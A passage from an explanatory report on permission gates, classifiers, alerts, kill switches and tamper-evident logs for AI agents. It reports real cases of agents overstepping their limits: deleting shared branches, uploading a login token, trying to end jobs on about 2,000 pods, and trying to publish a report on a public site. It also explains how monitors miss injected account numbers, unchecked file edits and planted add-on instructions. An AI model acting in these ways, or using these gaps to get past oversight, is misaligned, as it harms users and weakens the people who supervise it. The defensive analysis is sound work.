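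The classifier is a language model that works in two stages. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and tends to block unclear cases. The second reasons for longer about the calls the first flags. Anthropic tested both stages on calls by its own employees, on a small set of real actions that went beyond what a user had authorised, and on invented attempts to leak data.

| | False blocks, 10,000 real calls | Missed, 52 real overeager actions | Missed, 1,000 invented leaks |
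|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false blocks but lets more harm through. The 17% figure is the most relevant to safety because it comes from mistakes that agents really made. But it represents only about nine actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. It found apparent consent but didn't check whether that consent covered the particular action. For example, it might treat a request to clean up a code change as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions to fix this, but hasn't found a change whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

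Anthropic withholds tool outputs from the classifier because an attacker may have written them. If a planted file tells the agent to send its passwords to a website, the classifier receives the user's request and the command to send them, but not the planted text. The classifier can block the command because the user never asked for it, and the planted text can't directly influence that decision. Anthropic also removes the agent's own explanations, which might repeat the attacker's reasoning or mention a permission the user never gave. Including both kinds of text made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions.

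The drawback is that the classifier can't see where the details of an action came from. If an agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that name in a search result or made it up. Version B of the invoice attack would probably get through too, because the classifier would see the false account number but not its source.

A separate filter examines tool outputs before the agent reads them and adds a warning if the text looks like an attempt to hijack the agent. This helps with planted instructions, but a plain statement that a supplier has changed banks may not look suspicious.

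*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that auto mode missed 81.0% of unauthorised changes on deliberately ambiguous tasks, partly because agents made many of them through project-file edits that it doesn't check.

In August, Anthropic reported stronger results against planted instructions. It commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But the company's latest models had an average attack success rate of 0.09% even with permission checks switched off. Auto mode therefore had very few successful attacks to prevent, so the test is better evidence about the models than about auto mode. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) asked for more independent confirmation and suggested that a malicious software package might still carry an effective attack.

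Apollo Research, an AI safety company, gave the classifier a harder test with synthetic attacks designed to find its weaknesses. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Part of this drop came from attacks that Anthropic hadn't been given, so the improvement wasn't limited to known cases. The earlier comparison of CAPER with auto mode isn't a direct test of the product, because Wu and colleagues ran auto mode's classifier on GPT-5.6 Luna.

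### How many alerts would be real

An alert system for a large firm has to find a few harmful actions among a great many harmless ones. Suppose the firm's agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. The gate misses 17% of harmful actions, as in Anthropic's test, and raises a false alarm on an assumed 0.5% of harmless ones. The daily totals are:

- true alerts: 10 × 0.83 = 8.3
- false alerts: 99,990 × 0.005 ≈ 500

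About 8 alerts out of 508 are real, or 1.6%. More generally, let *p* be the share of actions that are harmful, *d* the share of harmful actions that the gate detects, and *f* its false-alarm rate. The share of alerts that are real is then

*pd* / [*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

Because *p* is so small, the false-alarm rate matters much more here than the miss rate. The table changes one part of the example at a time, except in the second row, which uses both first-stage rates from Anthropic's test.

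| Situation | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 8.3 | 500 | 1.6% |
| First stage of Anthropic's classifier alone | 9.3 | 8,499 | 0.1% |
| No harmful action missed | 10 | 500 | 2.0% |
| False-alarm rate cut to 0.05% | 8.3 | 50 | 14% |
| Only 5,000 consequential actions checked, including all 10 harmful ones | 8.3 | 25 | 25% |

The last row shows the benefit of checking only actions that can do real damage, if the false-alarm rate stays the same. That is probably optimistic, because these actions are more likely to look suspicious.

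At two minutes each, 508 alerts would take one person about 17 hours to review, or more than two eight-hour working days. If the reviewers did no better than Anthropic's testers, they would recognise only about one of the eight real alerts. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that a firm shouldn't ask a person about every suspicious call.

Anthropic mostly avoids this by telling the agent why a call was blocked and instructing it to look for a safer way. After a false block, the agent usually has to retry once. The software alerts the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If no user is present, it ends the agent's process.

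These thresholds are sensible, but an agent is more likely to reach the second in a long session. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, an agent that did nothing wrong would reach twenty blocks after about 5,000 checked calls. For long-running agents, a limit on recent blocks would probably be more useful than a limit on total blocks.

### What should trigger an alert

A single block can usually go into a log for later review. A person should hear about a problem promptly when the agent can't safely resolve it alone, or when waiting would make the harm harder to reverse. In practice, this would cover:

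- a consequential action that the gate is holding for approval
- repeated blocks in a short period
- a gate that has failed, or that someone has set to let calls through
- a payment or message whose outcome is unknown after a crash
- an undo that stopped because somebody else had changed the same record
- a document that turns out to be false after agents have acted on it.

For the last trigger, the alert should use provenance records to list every payment, saved memory and register entry that relied on the document.

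*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a gate, Aegis, that scans the text in each tool call's arguments for suspicious patterns, then checks the call against written rules. If the risk is high, Aegis pauses the agent and waits up to five minutes for a person to allow or block the call. The approval screen shows the reviewer the tool's name, the full arguments and the signs of risk that Aegis found.

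Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in its designers' own test and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls. All six were ordinary database searches that used "or" in a way that resembled an attack. The attacks were known types, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that Aegis may miss new ones. At the test's false-alarm rate of 1.2%, 100,000 harmless calls would produce about 1,200 false alerts.

The information on Aegis's screen would help a reviewer with version A, where the outside address is visibly wrong. It would help less with version B, because the reviewer also needs to know where the account number came from. The table shows how a better alert might present that payment, using illustrative times.

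| Part of the alert | What the bookkeeper would read |
|---|---|
| Action | Pay £4,200 to account 77015598 in the supplier's name |
| Sources | The number comes from a note received today from an unverified address. The supplier register lists 20481632 |
| Rule | A payment must use the account listed for that supplier |
| State | Held. No money has moved |
| Undo deadline | Decide by 16:00 or the request expires. Once released, a payment can't be recalled |

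An alert that shows the two account numbers together gives the bookkeeper something specific to check, unlike a generic prompt such as "High-risk payment: allow or block?" The alert should also include the supplier's telephone number from the register, since the attacker may have put a different number in the note.

The payment's state determines what the person should do next. If the payment is still waiting, they can refuse it. If the bank has it but hasn't completed it, they should contact the bank before investigating the agent. If the outcome is unknown, they should ask the bank whether the money has moved before retrying or requesting a refund. The alert therefore has to change whenever the state changes.

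If nobody answers an approval request in time, the gate should treat the silence as a refusal. A five-minute time limit may be reasonable when somebody is watching the agent work, but not when the agent runs overnight. A system that can stage actions could hold a payment until morning and let the agent continue with unrelated work.

The gate also needs to send the alert itself. Google's system sends the reason for a denial to the agent, which can explain it to the user. This is convenient when the agent has made an ordinary mistake, but an agent misled by a planted note might leave out the reason or repeat the attacker's explanation.

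### Who can stop the agent

The person who receives an alert needs a way to stop the agent that doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. A Claude Code hook can stop the agent completely and show the user a reason. Microsoft's toolkit includes a kill switch, and Aegis, by Yuan and colleagues, can automatically revoke an agent's access after repeated violations.

Stopping the agent doesn't necessarily stop its actions. A payment may already be with the bank, and an email may be in an outbox, waiting for another program to send it. A useful stop control would also freeze the outbox, cancel scheduled actions and suspend the agent's credentials. It should leave the logs and staged changes in place so that staff can work out what happened.

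A firm could reasonably let any employee who uses the agent stop it, since a mistaken stop usually causes only a delay. Restarting it or releasing held payments should require somebody who understands the alert and has authority over the money. That person has to be on call if the agent works overnight. They also need to be able to act at the bank, because switching off the agent won't recall a transfer already sent.

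### Logs that reveal tampering

After an incident, staff need a record of which action ran, who approved it and what information the gate had at the time. Someone who made a mistake, or an attacker with access to the system, may want to change that record.

Aegis makes such changes detectable with a hash chain. A hash function turns a record into a short fingerprint that almost certainly changes if any part of the record changes. Each new fingerprint also includes the previous one:

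*hₙ* = SHA-256(record *n* followed by *hₙ₋₁*)

SHA-256 is a standard hash function. Aegis also digitally signs each record with that agent's private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't create a new one.

Suppose record 1 shows that Aegis held the £4,200 payment, record 2 that an employee approved it, and record 3 that it went to the bank. The employee later changes record 2 to say they refused it. The changed record no longer matches its fingerprint. If the employee calculates a new fingerprint for record 2, it won't match the old one included in record 3. To hide the change, the employee would have to recalculate every later fingerprint and replace the signatures.

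This reveals a change but doesn't prevent it or restore the original record. Someone who obtains the private key could rebuild and sign the whole chain, or delete the newest records without breaking the links between the older ones. Regularly saving the latest fingerprint on a separate system makes both kinds of tampering easier to detect.

The log can't show actions that bypassed the gate. Yuan and colleagues don't claim that Aegis covers calls made outside the software it monitors. A valid signature also doesn't show that an approval was wise. If the bookkeeper approved a false account number, the log would accurately record the mistaken approval.

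### Incidents and near misses

Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases in which its agents went beyond what users intended. In one, an agent deleted branches (separate lines of work in a software project) from a shared server. In Anthropic's adapted version of the case, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", and it deleted branches whose names matched a pattern, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

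The missing defence was a confirmation step before bulk deletions on a shared system. If another computer still has an up-to-date copy of a deleted branch, somebody can often restore the branch by uploading that copy. Work that existed only on the server is harder to recover without a backup. Anthropic doesn't report whether the engineers restored the branches or how much they lost.

In another case, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal computing cluster. A gate that checked where credentials were going could have stopped the upload. Deleting the uploaded file wouldn't prove that nobody had copied the token, but the engineer could cancel it, which would make any copy useless, and create a new one. This compensating action works much better for a token than for the supplier list in version A, because the firm can't replace its suppliers' names and addresses.

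In a 2026 near miss reported by Anthropic, Claude tried during a long session to stop processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. If it had missed them, the firm could have restarted each job from its last saved checkpoint but would have lost the computing work done since.

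In a second near miss, Claude couldn't upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt. If the report had been published, backups could not have undone the disclosure. Staff could have taken the report down, but anyone who had already copied it would still have had it.

The two cases from the log came from overeager agents, and nothing in Anthropic's accounts of the near misses suggests planted text. They are evidence that gates matter even without an attacker. Uchibeke cites Cisco research that found real attempts to plant instructions, in more than 824 malicious add-ons for the agent OpenClaw, about 20% of its add-on registry. The attackers' methods also included hidden remote access and stealing login tokens. Add-ons were checked inadequately or not at all before agents could load them. Users could remove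 the add-ons and replace their tokens, but they couldn't recover data attackers had already taken. Uchibeke doesn't say how many agents followed the planted instructions, so the number of add-ons isn't a count of successful attacks.

None of these cases involves a false fact like the account number in version B. This may reflect how companies find incidents more than how often such fraud happens. A payment to a plausible but wrong account may trigger no block or alert, and the firm may learn of it only when the real supplier asks to be paid.
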